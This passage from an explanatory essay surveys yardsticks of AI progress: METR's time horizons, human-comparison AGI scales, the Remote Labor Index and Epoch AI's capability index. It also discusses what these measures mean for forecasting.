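Here h is the time horizon and β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) also uses the curve to calculate the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For example, a model with h = 4 hours and β = 1 succeeds at a third of 8-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour, and its 99% horizon is only about 2.4 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

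The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't imply that a model has an even chance at every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

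According to METR, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. By early 2026, METR's original task suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Understanding AI noted that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

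METR published an update with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities AI research depends on are becoming harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months. But the models did much worse on the update's more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

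Longer tasks will be increasingly hard to include. If the doubling continues, the horizon will reach a working year by about mid-2028. To measure that directly, METR would have to pay several people to spend a year on the same task. Tasks that no person has completed, such as proving an open conjecture, have no human completion time.

Difficulty may also rise unevenly with task length. METR assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect each doubling to add the same difficulty for tasks longer than those in the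 suite. They also estimated each model's ability directly, as in item response theory, and after rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks better than it tracks task length.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people who failed the tasks, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. None of these variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

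The trend shows no sign of a maximum. METR considered fitting a curve that levels off but rejected it, because growth in the time horizon hasn't slowed. The early part of such a curve looks just like continued exponential growth, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated maximum.

### Comparisons with people

Many AI companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental tasks as well as a person. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by how well they perform compared with people. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system as well as the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" as well as the top 1%. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They grade breadth separately, so AlphaFold, which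 predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman at a single task, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only "emerging", the lowest level. They left others to design the tests for assigning these levels.

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the idea into a score in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they rely on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results. It gives them ten domains, each worth 10 points:

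| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, because it couldn't retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. The total depends on the choice to weight all ten domains equally, much as the Legg–Hutter score depends on its choice of weights. If storing memories counted for half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest, GPT-5 would score about 32 instead of 57. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a high total can hide a crippling weakness in one essential ability.

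Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also divides cognition into ten parts, but puts more emphasis on faculties such as attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social understanding. It proposes giving the same new tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, then placing each system within the range of human results for each faculty. This would produce a profile in which a system could be above nearly everyone in one faculty and below nearly everyone in another.

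All three approaches set a threshold based on human performance, which a system can pass while still far from any maximum. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't score higher, although it does far better than GPT-5 on FrontierMath's hardest problems. Morris and colleagues' top level, "superhuman", likewise includes both a chess program slightly better than the world champion and one that plays perfectly.

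Supporters of a human-level threshold can answer that they never meant it as a ceiling. Employers and governments want to know when AI can replace people, and comparing it with them is the most direct way to find out. But AI abilities are so uneven that even this threshold is hard to interpret. A system that matches people in its weakest domain will probably be far beyond them in most others.

### Paid work

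The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how much real work AI agents can do. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. On average, each project took about 29 hours and cost about $630. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. The index is the percentage of projects for which human judges decide that a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

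The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Across all 240 projects, a score of 2.5% means 6 acceptable results, and 41.3% means about 99.

The index has a maximum of 100%, which an agent would reach by matching one freelancer on each project. An agent that did every project ten times as well would get the same score. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, so a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote jobs.

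In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers their successors and reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee.

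Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and they set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, without regard to what a person could do. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests.

### What forecasters gain and lose

A forecast that an agent will complete 90% of the Remote Labor Index by 2028 can be checked, whereas a forecast that AI will be "more intelligent than humans" by then can't be checked until people agree on a measure. Forecasters can also extend past trends and test the method on earlier data. Ho and colleagues projected their ability scores three years ahead, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The same method would have slightly underestimated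 progress in the year after September 2024, because the earlier trend didn't reflect how much reasoning models would help.

The conversion works because the yardsticks give largely similar results. Across the models that had both figures, Ho and colleagues' ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, not far from METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. The rates of progress also match. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's 131 days.

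This agreement is weaker evidence of general progress than it looks, because both measures rely mostly on tasks that a computer can grade, such as programming and mathematics. Developers can easily train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of ability had sped up since reasoning models appeared, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. Results on METR's open-ended tasks support that caution.

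When forecasters make a question precise, it therefore matches what they wanted to know less closely. By METR's measure, GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, but it satisfied judges on only about a fifth of freelance projects that took people less time than that on average. The two figures would lead to quite different predictions of when AI will run a laboratory or replace an accountant.

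The type of scale also affects what a trend can predict. The Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in its first 13 months, or about 3 percentage points a month. A straight line at that rate would reach 100% in mid-2028 and then predict impossible scores. Scores on a fixed set of tasks usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising fastest when models reach the difficulty of a typical task, so the increase may reflect the difficulty of the projects as much as the improvement in the agents. The ECI and the time horizon avoid this problem because they have no upper limit.

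But neither scale is entirely fixed. Epoch AI recalculates all ECI scores whenever it adds data, so a model's score can change slightly even if nobody has retested it. METR's estimates changed in March 2026 when it corrected a curve-fitting mistake. Short-term changes in the trend are also hard to interpret. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change.

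### Scores for models of the same size

Like the Legg–Hutter score, these yardsticks depend only on what a model does, so size has to be added separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this by plotting its index against the number of parameters a model uses per token. Inkling 2 Mini, an open model that Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored only 20, but no model that uses as few parameters per token scored higher.

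Epoch AI's data allow a similar comparison over time, because the names of many open models include their size. These four all have about 30 billion parameters:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | February 2023 | 106.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 |

The score rose by more than 35 points in just over three years with almost no change in model size. The last model scored 16 points higher than GPT-4, the best model of early 2023. The largest of the original LLaMA models had nine times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only 14 points more. Better training recipes have therefore raised scores at this size more than a ninefold increase in parameters did in the LLaMA family, although some of the gain may come from newer models writing more reasoning before they answer.

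A model's size affects some abilities more than others. In the ADeLe profiles, knowledge depended heavily on the number of parameters, while training models to reason improved their logic and abstraction. This fits Li's finding that obscure facts take up space in a network but reasoning skill can be compressed. A single index combines knowledge and reasoning, so two models of different sizes can get the same score with different mixes of the two.

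These comparisons mostly cover open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the number of parameters in their best systems, so outsiders can't tell how large a network has to be to reach an ECI of 166 with today's methods.
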